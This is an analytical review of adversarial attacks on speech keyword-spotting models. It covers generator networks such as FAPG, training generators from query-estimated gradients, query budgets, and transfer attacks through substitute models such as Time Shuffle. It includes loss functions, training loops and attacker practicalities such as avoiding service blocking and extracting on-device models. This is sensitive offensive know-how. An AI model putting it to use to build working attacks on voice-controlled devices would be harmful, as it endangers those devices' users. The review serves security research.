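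The first half of the network, the encoder, shortens the clip. Each of its blocks slides a set of filters along the time axis and then drops every second time step. FAPG has five such blocks, which reduce 16,000 steps to 500, each corresponding to 2 milliseconds of sound. A filter 15 steps wide, the width in the original Wave-U-Net, spans less than a millisecond at the start of the encoder and 30 milliseconds at the end. The network can therefore respond both to the fine shape of the waveform and to longer patterns such as part of a vowel.

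The second half, the decoder, restores the original length. Each of its five blocks doubles the number of steps by linear interpolation and applies more filters. Stoller and colleagues chose interpolation because the usual method of upsampling left a high-frequency buzz in the output. Each decoder block also receives the encoder's features at the same time resolution, which brings back timing details lost when the encoder shortened the input.

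With only these parts, an attacker would have to train a separate network for each target label, as Baluja and Fischer did. FAPG instead has a feature map for each label, an array of numbers trained together with the network's weights. To make the spotter output "no", the attacker joins the map for "no" to the features between the encoder and decoder. Xie and colleagues put the maps there because the features are smallest at that point, so each map takes little memory.

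Ten separate generators for the ten commands would occupy 23.8 MB, while the shared one occupies 2.4 MB. The saving grows with the number of labels. For a speaker-recognition model that distinguishes 109 people, separate generators would occupy 259 MB and a shared one 3.53 MB, so each further speaker adds about 0.01 MB instead of 2.4 MB. With ten commands, even the separate generators would fit easily on a phone, so the more useful saving is probably that the attacker trains one network instead of ten.

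### Training with the target's true gradients

Each training step works as follows:

1. Take 100 clips from the training set and pick one target label t at random.
2. Join the map for t to the generator and compute a perturbation δ for each clip.
3. Clip every value of δ to the range from −τ to τ.
4. Add δ to the clip and run the target model on the sum.
5. Compute the loss and use its gradient to adjust the generator and the map for t. The target model stays as it is.

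The loss for one clip has two terms:

loss = −log Pₜ(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₂

The first term is the cross-entropy for the target label. The second penalizes the size of the perturbation, where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of its squared sample values and β is 0.1.

Suppose the target model gives "no" a probability of 0.02 on a clean clip of "yes". The first term is then 3.91. A perturbation that raises the probability to 0.90 lowers this term to 0.11. If all 16,000 samples of the perturbation have a size of 0.03, ‖δ‖₂ is 0.03 × √16,000 = 3.8 and the penalty is 0.38. The total is 0.49, compared with 3.91 for silence, so training pushes the generator towards this perturbation rather than silence. A perturbation half as large that kept the probability at 0.90 would reduce the total to 0.30.

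The fifth step requires white-box access. By the chain rule, the effect of a generator weight θ on the loss is a product of two factors:

∂loss/∂θ = ∂loss/∂δ · ∂δ/∂θ

The attacker can always calculate the second factor, which depends only on the generator. The first depends on how the target model's probabilities change with each audio sample. Xie and colleagues calculated it exactly by backpropagating through the target network, so FAPG's results don't show what an attacker without that network's parameters could achieve.

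The clipping limit τ starts at 0.1, drops to 0.05 after 3,000 steps and to 0.03 after 7,000. Xie and colleagues found that training converged better this way, but they don't explain why. Carlini and Wagner describe a likely cause in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Once clipping holds a value at the limit, small changes to the unclipped value have no effect, so its gradient is zero and gives the optimiser no direction in which to move it. A wide limit at the start leaves more values unclipped while the generator is still learning what changes the label.

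### Success and speed on speech commands

In the speech-command experiment, Xie and colleagues attacked the Sainath-Parada CNN, which had 89.2% accuracy on ten commands. They compared FAPG with three white-box attacks that work on each clip separately, all with the same limit of 0.03 per sample.

The simplest of the three, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates the gradient once and moves every sample by the full limit in the direction that lowers the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test of robustness, takes many smaller steps. For a targeted attack, each step is:

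δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇loss), −ε, ε)

The step size α is usually a fraction of ε. PGD calculates a new gradient after every step, so it can change direction, which FGSM can't do because it takes only one step.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, which ZOO imitates without gradients, looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f stays above zero until the model outputs the target label. If c is too small, the attack leaves the label unchanged, and if c is too large, the perturbation is louder than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the optimisation for different values of c. In their original tests on images, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values with 10,000 steps each.

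| Attack | Success rate | Time per clip | Success rate within 0.065 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.89% | 0.05 s | 11.89% |
| PGD | 96.03% | 1.36 s | 11.96% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.92% | 9.16 s | 13.26% |
| FAPG | 97.77% | 0.05 s | 97.77% |

FAPG matched the best of the other attacks and was 183 times as fast as Carlini-Wagner. The 214-fold speedup in the abstract by Xie and colleagues comes from their speaker-recognition experiment, where Carlini-Wagner took 10.74 seconds. Neither ratio is a good measure of the time a generator saves, because Carlini-Wagner spends much of its time shrinking a working perturbation. Its speed also depends on its settings, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that it runs faster with a fixed c. PGD is the better comparison, and FAPG was 27 times as fast as PGD.

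The results in the last column are less dramatic than they look, because Xie and colleagues set the budget at 0.065 seconds to match the approximate time of one step of PGD or Carlini-Wagner, so each attack got only one step. At that pace, the full runs correspond to about 21 steps of PGD and 141 of Carlini-Wagner. The experiment shows that one step is too few, but not how many steps PGD needs to become dangerous.

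A success rate of 12% may not mean that the attack had any effect. If Xie and colleagues drew each target at random from all ten labels, about one clip in ten already had its target label and counted as a success without any perturbation. The speaker-recognition results fit this explanation. With 109 speakers, such accidental successes would make up 0.92% of attempts, and one step of PGD reached 0.96%. Xie and colleagues don't say that they excluded these clips. Without them, FAPG's own success rate would still be about 97.5%.

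FAPG's perturbations were also louder than some earlier ones. Its limit of 0.03 is about four times the limit Alzantot and colleagues set for their genetic algorithm. Xie and colleagues report no listening test. *SirenAttack* needed 101 seconds per clip, about 2,000 times as long as FAPG, for a 95.3% success rate on the same CNN design. Much of that difference arises because FAPG had access to the parameters, while *SirenAttack* used only the label scores.

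### A test on a newer model

*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) tested FAPG again on a harder target, a transformer that recognises 35 spoken words with 98.37% accuracy, and compared it with two other generators. One follows *Fast speech adversarial example generation for keyword spotting system with conditional GAN* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which gave the generator the target label as an extra input, added a discriminator, and trained against several keyword spotters at once. Like Xie and colleagues, Wang and colleagues calculated gradients through the target models.

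The other generator, Bhattacharya and colleagues' own, alters a compressed version of the clip instead of adding noise to the waveform. A neural audio codec, a network for compressing sound, first converts the clip into a much shorter code. The generator shifts this code towards the target label, and the codec's decoder turns the result back into sound.

| Attack | Success rate, targeted | Time per clip |
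|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 93.56% | 0.0158 s |
| FAPG | 80.77% | 0.0153 s |
| Codec generator | 77.65% | 0.0067 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, 50 steps | 66.22% | 13.27 s |
| PGD, 10 steps | 12.63% | 2.49 s |

FAPG also works on a more accurate model with a different architecture, but its success rate there is 17 percentage points lower than on the CNN. The two experiments differed in the number of labels, the target model and the implementation, so we can't attribute the drop to any one of them.

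The low figure for PGD is weak evidence of how well the method can work, because of the settings used. Its perturbation limit was 0.01, a third of the limit that Xie and colleagues used, and its step size was also 0.01. With steps that large, each audio sample can move between only a few values, which removes most of the benefit of taking several steps. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't report how loud the generators' perturbations were, so some of the generators' advantage may come from louder noise. The codec generator limits how far the code may move, but this puts no fixed bound on the change to any audio sample.

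All three generators took less than 16 milliseconds to make a perturbation. The codec generator's 24-fold speedup over earlier generators, reported in its paper's abstract, comes from speaker verification. On speech commands, the codec generator was only 2.3 times as fast as FAPG.

### What the time per clip leaves out

FAPG needs the complete recording before it can start its 0.05-second computation, so its speed doesn't help against live speech. Cutting the clip into short pieces wouldn't fully solve this, because Wave-U-Net's filters extend in both directions and each value of the perturbation depends partly on later sound. Loudness is another obstacle because, as *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) points out, an attacker doesn't know the energy of future speech and has to estimate it or set the volume in advance. UAPG, Xie and colleagues' universal version of FAPG, avoids the wait by preparing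 one perturbation for all clips.

Xie and colleagues illustrate why speed matters with an attacker who has a brief chance to record the victim, immediately computes a perturbation, preferably on a phone, and injects it into the victim's speech on the spot. FAPG doesn't fit this situation well, because it computes each perturbation for its input clip, and the victim's next words will be different. On recorded speech, the generator is 1.3 seconds faster per clip than PGD on the hardware they used, which would rarely decide whether an attack succeeds. Its speed matters more on a slow device, where 21 steps of PGD could take much longer, or for an attacker with thousands of recordings to alter.

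The comparison also leaves out training, and Xie and colleagues don't report how long it took or what hardware they used. The settings, 10,000 steps with 100 clips each, imply that training required a million gradients from the target model, one for each altered clip. With the same number of gradients, PGD could attack about 48,000 clips at 21 gradients per clip, and Carlini-Wagner about 7,000 at 141 per clip.

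Measured in hours, the generator might make up for its training sooner, because a graphics card processes 100 clips together much faster than one after another. If a training step took 0.2 seconds, the whole training would take 33 minutes, as long as running PGD on about 1,500 clips one at a time. An attacker who only cares about the delay during the attack can ignore the training time, because training happens beforehand.

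However, *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018), which works on images, notes that an attacker has to retrain the generator whenever the defender changes the model, although a few passes over the data were enough when starting from a trained generator. Training takes much more work for an attacker without the target's parameters, who would have to estimate each of the million gradients from queries.

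## Training a generator against a model that cannot be opened

An attacker without the target's parameters can train a generator like FAPG by using queries to estimate how each audio sample affects the target's output. The rest of the calculation is exact because it involves only the attacker's own network.

*Generation of Black-box Audio Adversarial Examples Based on Gradient Approximation and Autoencoders* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses gradient approximation to train a network that attacks keyword spotters. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) explain the underlying technique in more detail, though they use it to copy image classifiers.

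### Splitting the gradient in two

The generator's weights affect the loss only through the perturbation δ = G(x). For a single weight θⱼ, the chain rule therefore gives a sum over the 16,000 audio samples:

∂loss/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ (∂loss/∂δᵢ) · (∂δᵢ/∂θⱼ)

The attacker can calculate the second factor exactly for every sample and weight. Together these values form a matrix J, the generator's Jacobian. The attacker replaces the first factor, the slope of the loss at the target model's input, with an estimate ĝᵢ made from queries:

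∂loss/∂θ ≈ Jᵀ · ĝ

For a generator with 600,000 weights, J would have 9.6 billion entries, but the attacker never has to construct it, because standard neural network software computes Jᵀ · ĝ in one backward pass. The attacker supplies ĝ at the generator's output, in place of the gradient that the target network would provide in white-box training.

A clip of two samples shows the calculation. Let x = (1, 2), with values larger than real samples to keep the arithmetic simple, and let the generator have a single weight w and output δ = w · x. With w = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, 0.2), so the attacker queries the target around (1.1, 2.2). Suppose the estimated gradient is (0.5, −0.5). Raising the first sample would then increase the loss, and raising the second would reduce it. The two samples of δ change by 1 and 2 for each unit of w, so the slope for w is:

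0.5 · 1 + (−0.5) · 2 = −0.5

With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 − 0.1 · (−0.5) = 0.15, and the perturbation becomes (0.15, 0.30). If the estimate is accurate, the loss falls by about 0.025. This generator can only scale the whole clip, so the first sample moves in the wrong direction, but the change in the second sample lowers the loss by more than the change in the first raises it.

Suppose a second clip, (2, 1), has the same estimated gradient. Its slope is 0.5 · 2 + (−0.5) · 1 = 0.5, which cancels the slope from the first clip, so w does not change. A single weight can't lower the loss on both clips, but a real generator has enough weights to treat recordings differently, and training adjusts them to lower the average loss over all recordings.

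The attacker only has to estimate the gradient for the part of the loss that depends on the target's outputs. If the loss also includes a penalty on the size of δ, or a term from a discriminator that the attacker trains to make the altered clips sound natural, the attacker can calculate the gradients of those terms exactly and without queries.

### Why the attacker estimates at the input

An attacker could avoid the chain rule by randomly changing the generator's weights and measuring the effect on the loss. Kariyappa and colleagues reject this approach because, with a fixed number of queries, the gradient estimate becomes less accurate as the number of values being changed grows. A generator can have millions of weights, while each of their colour images has only 3,072 numbers.

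The same argument applies to audio. FAPG takes up 2.4 MB, or about 600,000 weights at four bytes each, while a one-second clip has 16,000 samples. With ten random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is typically 0.025 over the samples and 0.004 over the weights. A larger generator would lower only the second figure, so an attacker who estimates the gradient over the samples can use one without needing more queries per estimate.

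The trial changes can push an input outside the range that the target accepts. Both papers avoid this by ending the generator with a tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and estimating the gradient for the values just before the tanh. In an audio attack, only samples near the maximum amplitude a file can hold cause this problem. The trial changes can exceed the limit ε, which applies only to the finished perturbation.

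### The training loop

Adapted to a keyword spotter, the loop that Kariyappa and colleagues use for their generator looks like this:

1. Take a batch of clips, compute a perturbation for each with the generator, and limit its values to the range from −ε to ε.
2. Query the target model with each altered clip and calculate the loss from the probabilities it returns.
3. For each altered clip, draw m random directions, query the model after a small step in each one, and combine the m changes in the loss into an estimated gradient.
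4. Pass the estimated gradients backwards through the generator to get a slope for every weight, averaged over the batch.
5. Move the weights a small step against these slopes and return to step 1 with a new batch.

Each clip requires m + 1 queries every time it appears in a batch. After training, the attacker runs only the generator and adds its output to the recording, which takes no queries.

The third step requires score-based access. With decision-only access, the attacker would have to measure distances to the decision boundary, and each measurement would take a dozen or more queries.

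An attacker also has to choose a loss that doesn't flatten too early, because rounding erases the differences between answers where the loss is flat. When copying a classifier, Truong and colleagues first used the usual measure of disagreement between two sets of probabilities, whose gradient shrinks as the copy improves. They then replaced it with differences between logits, the numbers a network produces just before the softmax. The copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.7% to 88.1% with the same number of queries.

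The target returns probabilities, so the attacker first has to recover the logits. Each log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every label. The logits of the tested networks averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean log-probability removes the constant. The targeted loss from ZOO doesn't need this correction, because it subtracts one log-probability from another, which cancels the constant.

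### How poor an estimate can be

With ten directions, the estimated gradient for a one-second clip is typically forty times as long as the true one, and almost all of it is error. Training can still make progress because the error is not biased toward any direction. The errors for different clips are independent, so averaging over a batch of 100 reduces them to about a tenth, while any part of the gradient that the clips share remains. Thousands of training steps average the errors further.

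The experiments on copying image classifiers test whether this is enough. The attacker has no training images, so a generator turns random numbers into images on which the target and the attacker's copy disagree. The copy then learns to match the target's outputs on these images. The generator gets its gradients through the loop above.

Kariyappa and colleagues used ten directions to estimate each gradient and 30 million queries in all. Their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for the original. They then repeated the attack with exact gradients from the target, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Exact gradients improved the copy's accuracy by 3.8% on average with budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, but the difference was negligible at 30 million.

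A single direction per image can be enough to estimate a useful gradient. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to train a copy to 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction per image, and 20 million with ten. The single-direction estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, but the measured change in the loss gives it the correct sign, so a small enough step still helps. When they reversed the sign at random half the time as a control, the copy's accuracy never rose above 20% on a task with ten labels.

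The two papers differ on how well *MAZE* works. When Truong and colleagues reimplemented it from the published description, their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached only 45.6% accuracy with 20 million queries. Kariyappa and colleagues found that using a single direction gave worse results than using ten on that dataset. Settings such as the loss and the optimiser probably explain part of the difference. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their results can be sensitive to such settings, and that their query counts exclude the queries used to find good ones.

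Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) report a less encouraging result in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, whose set-up is closer to the audio attack. They placed a trainable network in front of a fixed black-box classifier and trained it with the same chain rule, but as a defence: the network removes noise from images so that the classifier resists perturbations. The protected classifier labelled 71.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly when the network was trained with exact gradients, but only 44.8% when the gradients were estimated from 192 directions. The share of images for which the defence could guarantee a correct label under small perturbations fell from 30.2% to 5.1%.

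They had one direction for every 16 inputs. The same ratio for a one-second clip would take 1,000 directions. But Truong and colleagues succeeded with one direction for 3,072 inputs, so the ratio alone doesn't determine whether training works. The difference is probably in the tasks, because a generator that only has to find images on which two classifiers disagree has many acceptable outputs, while a denoiser has to return an image very close to the original. An attack on a keyword spotter seems to lie between these cases, since many perturbations can change a label, but each has to stay within ε and suit its clip.

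Zhang and colleagues improved their results by inserting an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier and estimating the gradient with respect to the autoencoder's short code instead of the full image. On a test with smaller perturbations, the share of guaranteed labels rose from 19.2% to 54.9%. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) continues this work with a denoiser based on U-Net, an image-processing network related to the Wave-U-Net in FAPG.

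An attacker could do something similar with sound by having the generator output a short code that a fixed decoder expands into a perturbation. With a 500-number code, ten directions would give a typical cosine of 0.14 instead of 0.025. But the generator could then produce only perturbations that the decoder can express, which might exclude the best ones for a given clip.

### A generator for keyword spotting

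Huang (2020) first described the audio attack in a master's thesis at National Tsing Hua University, which has the same title as the later journal article. According to the thesis abstract, the attack uses approximated gradients to train an autoencoder, which then generates adversarial examples without a separate search for each one. In AutoZOOM, by contrast, Tu and colleagues train an autoencoder without the target model's outputs and still run a search for each image, using half of the autoencoder to shorten it.

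According to both abstracts, the network fools a black-box keyword spotter after one inference, takes less than 0.004 seconds, and has a higher success rate than previous attacks. The abstracts don't give the success rate itself or name the attacks in the comparison. They also leave out:

- whether the attack is targeted,
- whether the target returns scores or only labels,
- how loud the perturbations are,
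- the network's layers and loss,
- the number of training queries, and
- the hardware.

The thesis cites the Speech Commands dataset and *Hello Edge*, but these citations don't establish which models Huang attacked. The abstracts also don't state that the gradient is estimated at the target's input, as in *MAZE*, though this would be the natural choice for a network of any size.

The missing loudness figure matters most for the claim of a higher success rate. An attack that allows louder noise could succeed more often than *SirenAttack* and the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues without being a better method.

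The generator's time of 0.004 seconds is about 9,000 times shorter than the 37 seconds that the genetic algorithm needed for a typical clip. A much faster graphics card would explain only part of this gap, because the genetic algorithm queries the target over hundreds of rounds while the generator doesn't query it at all. We can't conclude that the network is faster than FAPG, which took 0.05 seconds, because the two times may come from different hardware. The 0.004 seconds also can't include training time. Huang and colleagues call the attack "real-time", apparently because of this computing speed and not because it works on live speech.

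### Several models and defended models

Huang extended the attack in two ways, both of which also appear in the journal article. The first is an ensemble attack, whose adversarial examples are meant to fool several keyword spotters at once. This would help an attacker who doesn't know which of several models a device runs.

The chain rule allows an attack on several models at once with little change to the method. The attacker adds up the models' losses, estimates the gradient of each loss, and passes the sum of the gradients back through the generator. The attacker must query each model separately, so three models require three times as many queries as one.

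A change to the generator that lowers one model's loss can also raise another's. In the two-sample example, the first model's estimated gradient of (0.5, −0.5) gave a slope of −0.5 for w. Suppose a second model's estimate is (0.2, 0.1), which gives a slope of 0.4. The average slope is −0.05, so a step of 0.1 raises w from 0.1 to 0.105. This lowers the first model's loss by 0.0025 and raises the second's by 0.002. If this continued, the generator would fool only the first model. An attacker who needs to fool both could instead reduce whichever loss is currently higher.

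The abstracts describe the results as promising but don't give the number of models, how their losses are combined, or the success rates. An ensemble result shows that one perturbation can fool several models used in training, but not whether it would fool a model the attacker never queried.

The second extension is an attack on keyword spotters that use existing defences. Query-based training has an advantage over white-box training here. Some defences process the sound before it reaches the network, for example by rounding its samples, and the exact gradient through such a step may be zero or undefined. An attacker who estimates gradients can treat the defence and the network as one black box and observe how the final probabilities change. The trial steps must be large enough to change the rounded samples. If a defence adds random noise, the estimates are less accurate and the attacker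 needs more queries.

What the test on defended models shows depends on whether Huang and colleagues added the defence before or after training the generator. If they added it afterwards, a success would mean that the perturbations happened to survive it. A generator trained against the defended model could adapt to the defence, so a failure would be stronger evidence that the defence works. The abstracts don't specify the order or which defences they used, but the thesis does cite work on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

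### Other generative models in audio attacks

A generative model used in an audio attack doesn't necessarily learn from queries. In *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019) trained a network called WaveGAN to produce perturbations that sound like birdsong. They attacked the Sainath-Parada CNN with one clip of "yes" and one of "no", and the CNN classified both as "stop".

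A discriminator compared the generator's output with real bird recordings, and the target model's loss measured how far the altered clip was from being classified as "stop". Training updated the generator's weights using the gradient of the sum of these two signals. Computing that gradient requires access to the target's parameters, so the attack is white-box.

For images, Yakura and colleagues used a method that needs only loss values to choose where to place a small picture of a moth on a road sign or photograph. They drew random positions and gradually favoured those with a lower loss. They still produced the moth's pixels with a generator trained with the target's gradients. They suggest choosing the starting time of the birdsong in a similar way, but did not test this.

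Their network also has to be retrained for each new clip, because it turns random numbers into many perturbations for one clip and one target label. The attack's advantage is that listeners can hear the perturbation without becoming suspicious. Of 25 people who listened to the two altered clips, all wrote down the original words and none heard "stop". Six mentioned birds in the background, and nobody considered the clips suspicious. The paper gives no success rate or computing time for the audio attack, and two clips are too few to estimate a success rate.

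Zong, Chow and Susilo (2021), in *Black-Box Audio Adversarial Example Generation Using Variational Autoencoder*, attacked speech-to-text systems instead of keyword spotters. They wanted to send fewer requests to the target, because a large number could trigger an alert. A variational autoencoder maps each input to a range of possible codes and learns to turn any code in that range back into something like the input, so small changes to a code tend to produce plausible sounds.

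This attack is black-box, and *Adversarial Examples and Trojan Attacks in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Zong, 2023) also classifies it that way. It is unclear from the abstracts where the autoencoder's training signal comes from. The autoencoder could learn from speech recordings alone, as AutoZOOM's learns from images, or from the target model's outputs. If it learns from recordings alone, the attack would query the target only when attacking a particular recording. The method would resemble the one by Huang and colleagues only if the autoencoder learns from the target's outputs.

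### The queries behind a fast attack

A generator trained with estimated gradients makes its queries before the attack, and their number doesn't appear in a time per clip. Huang and colleagues don't state a number in their abstract, so the following is only an illustration. It takes the training length and batch size from FAPG, 10,000 steps with 100 clips each, and the ten directions from *MAZE*. Each clip then needs 11 queries per step:

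10,000 · 100 · 11 = 11 million queries

The next table varies the number of directions. The third column uses the *Hello Edge* microcontroller's time of 12 milliseconds per decision, and the last column assumes that the attacker plays each one-second clip aloud to a device.

| Directions per clip | Queries | As files, 12 ms each | Played aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 7 hours | 23 days |
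| 10 | 11 million | 37 hours | 127 days |
| 100 | 101 million | 14 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 139 days | 32 years |

These totals may be too low, because FAPG took 10,000 steps with exact gradients, and noisy gradients require smaller steps, so probably more of them. Work on image classifiers suggests a similar order of magnitude. Kariyappa and colleagues used 30 million queries, about 20 million of them to train the generator.

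The attacker can also use fewer queries, because the first query for each clip shows whether the perturbation works. If it does, the attacker can skip the other ten and use only the exact gradient of the size penalty to make the perturbation quieter. Once the perturbations work on 90% of the clips in a batch, the average falls from 11 queries per clip to 2.

Training a generator makes more sense the more recordings the attacker wants to alter. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* puts *SirenAttack* at about 7,500 queries per clip. At that rate, 11 million queries would be enough to attack almost 1,500 clips separately. An attacker with only a few recordings would do better to search for each perturbation separately, unless the victim's device allows no queries during the attack or the attacker can't wait for the search.

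The attacker also needs somewhere to make the queries. An online service that returns probabilities could charge for 11 million requests or block the account that sends them. The attacker could avoid this by buying a smart speaker, but 127 days of continuous playback is impractical, and the speaker reveals only whether it woke up.

The attacker is best placed when they can run a copy of the model on their own computer and see its scores. Truong and colleagues point out that the number of queries matters less when the target is available offline, for example because it ships on a device. A graphics card can process many one-second clips at once, so 11 million queries might take less than a day. But someone who can take the model off a device can often read its parameters too, and could then train the generator with exact gradients. Estimated gradients are useful mainly when the manufacturer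 has encrypted the parameters or locked them inside a chip that still outputs the probabilities.

Even in that case, an attacker could use the queries to train a copy of the model instead of training the generator directly. Truong and colleagues needed 2 million queries to copy a classifier of house-number photographs, and the copy reached 95.2% accuracy compared with the original's 96.2%. The attacker can calculate the copy's gradients exactly and use them to train as many generators as needed, each for a different target label or noise limit, without querying the original again. However, a perturbation that fools the copy may not fool the original.

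## Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker can prepare perturbations on a substitute model and use them against the target. The substitute can be a copy trained on the target's outputs, a public model, or a model the attacker trains on Speech Commands. With either of the last two, the attack needs no queries to the target.

### Why perturbations transfer and why they often don't

Two spotters that can both tell "yes" from "no" probably use some of the same sounds to do it, so a perturbation that disturbs those sounds can mislead both. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, approximate the effect of a small perturbation on the target's loss by its slopes:

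L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · δᵢ

The attacker must choose δ from the substitute's slopes instead. Suppose these are (4, −1, 2) for a clip of three samples. One step of FGSM gives δ = (ε, −ε, ε), which raises the substitute's loss by 7ε. If the target's slopes are (3, 2, 1), the same δ raises its loss by 3ε − 2ε + ε = 2ε. An attacker who knew the target's slopes could have raised its loss by 6ε. The perturbation transfers well when the two models' slopes have the same sign on the samples that matter most to the target.

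More attack steps on the substitute don't necessarily improve transfer, because they can fit the perturbation to details that only this model has. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that this overfitting is the main reason attacks transfer poorly. Deng and colleagues add that a perturbation can also overfit the recording it was made for.

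Early results on speech were discouraging. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition, found that targeted examples made with gradients did not transfer even between recognisers trained in the same way. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause with a small recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine, trained on Speech Commands. It spelled out each word by assigning a letter to every frame. They trained it five times with the same settings, attacked each copy, and tested the results on the other four. Then they repeated the experiment with one change at a time:

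| Change to the recogniser or task | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolution instead of a recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per clip instead of letters | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row | 4% |

The version with one label per clip is a keyword spotter, so the poor transfer between transcription systems is weak evidence about keyword spotting. But the 99% figure is optimistic, because the substitute and the target had the same architecture and training data, which a real attacker could rarely arrange. Abdullah and colleagues also set no fixed limit on the perturbation and kept only examples that the substitute assigned to the target label with more than 99% confidence.

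Vadillo and Santana (2019), in *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification*, used a slightly less similar pair of spotters. The models shared a convolutional architecture but differed in their weights and in how they computed MFCCs. One recognised 99.5% of silent clips and the other only 56.6%. Vadillo and Santana report that universal perturbations still carried over "to a significant extent".

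### Time Shuffle

Deng and colleagues test transfer between spotters with different architectures. Their attack, Time Shuffle, is based on the observation that these models still recognize most clips after the speech is reordered. When they cut clips into three pieces and put the pieces in random order, BC-ResNet's accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 88%, and the Keyword Transformer's from 99.7% to 98%. The third model, Wav2KWS, adapts a network pre-trained on general speech to keyword spotting, and its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 81%.

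Deng and colleagues conclude that the models rely mostly on short local patterns, not on the order of sounds across the word. The three-piece test alone is weak evidence for this, because a short word may fit largely inside one piece, and moving that piece only shifts the word in time. In a more convincing second test, they kept the phonemes (individual speech sounds) in order but shuffled three pieces within each one, which made the speech unintelligible. The Keyword Transformer still classified 94% of the clips correctly, and the other two models just over 70%.

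A model can also rely on different parts of a clip when their order changes. For one clip of "bird", Deng and colleagues estimated how much each part contributed to BC-ResNet's answer. In the original clip, the answer depended mainly on "br" and the vowel. After shuffling, it depended on the vowel and the final "d", and the model still gave "bird" a probability of 97%. A perturbation that only disturbs "br" might therefore fail on another model that relies more on the "d".

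Time Shuffle tries to disturb more of this evidence by adding up gradients from several orderings of the same clip:

g = ∇L(x + δ) + w · [∇L(τ₁(x + δ)) + … + ∇L(τ_M(x + δ))]

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

L is the substitute's cross-entropy loss for the true label, and an untargeted attack raises this loss. Each τ is a new random reordering of the clip. Reordering only moves samples, so the slope calculated for a sample in its new position also applies to that sample in the original clip.

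Deng and colleagues use three reorderings per step (M = 3) with a weight of w = 1/3. Suppose the slope for one sample is 0.4 in the original order and −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 in the three reorderings. The weighted sum is 0.4 + (−1.5)/3 = −0.1, so the attack lowers this sample, while the plain iterative attack would raise it. The attack can thus favor a change that raises the loss in several orders over one that raises it only in the original.

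With 30 steps of α = 0.001, each clip requires 120 gradients from the substitute and no queries to the target. A sample reaches the limit of ε = 0.03 only if it moves in the same direction at every step, so two attacks with the same limit can differ in loudness. The comparison below doesn't control for loudness.

The experiment used 350 clips covering all 35 words in the second version of Speech Commands, with BC-ResNet as the substitute. The table gives the share of clips that each target misclassified:

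| Input | Wav2KWS | Keyword Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean clips | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Plain iterative attack | 43.0% | 50.3% |
| Best result of six other methods | 53.7% | 52.3% |
| Time Shuffle, clip in three pieces | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Time Shuffle within phonemes | 56.1% | 58.6% |

The plain attack and both versions of Time Shuffle fooled BC-ResNet on every clip, so the drop in success on other models is large. Still, more than half of the perturbations worked on models that were not used to make them.

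Wav2KWS misclassified 13.7% of the clean clips, so the attack didn't cause all of its errors. To exclude such errors, Vadillo and Santana count only clips that the model classified correctly before the attack. If the clips that Wav2KWS already got wrong stayed wrong, the plain attack fooled it on 34% of the remaining clips, and Time Shuffle within phonemes fooled it on 49%. The corresponding figures for the Keyword Transformer are 50% and 58%. The Keyword Transformer was thus easier to fool despite being more accurate, but two targets are too few to establish a pattern.

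Time Shuffle's lead over the strongest competing method on Wav2KWS is 2.4 percentage points, or about eight clips, which could be due to chance. Its gain over the plain attack is larger but depends on the settings. Raising w from 1/3 to 1 lowered the average error on the two targets by 11.5 points, which would leave Time Shuffle no better than the plain attack. An attacker who can't query the target would have to choose w by testing on other models. Combining Time Shuffle with existing methods usually helped, but it made one that transforms the clip's spectrum 5 to 9 points worse.

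### Training the substitute on the target's labels

Deng and colleagues could use a substitute trained on the same dataset as the targets. An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data can instead train a substitute to imitate the target's outputs, even if those outputs are only labels.

*A Practical Black-Box Attack Against Autonomous Speech Recognition Model* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a substitute model to attack models trained on Speech Commands. To limit queries, it uses data augmentation, which creates more training clips by altering existing ones. For example, an attacker can shift a clip in time or add some noise, and assume that the target would give the altered copy the same label.

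They then search for a perturbation on the substitute with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates. In its usual form, it creates a new candidate from three existing ones, a, b and c:

new = a + F · (b − c)

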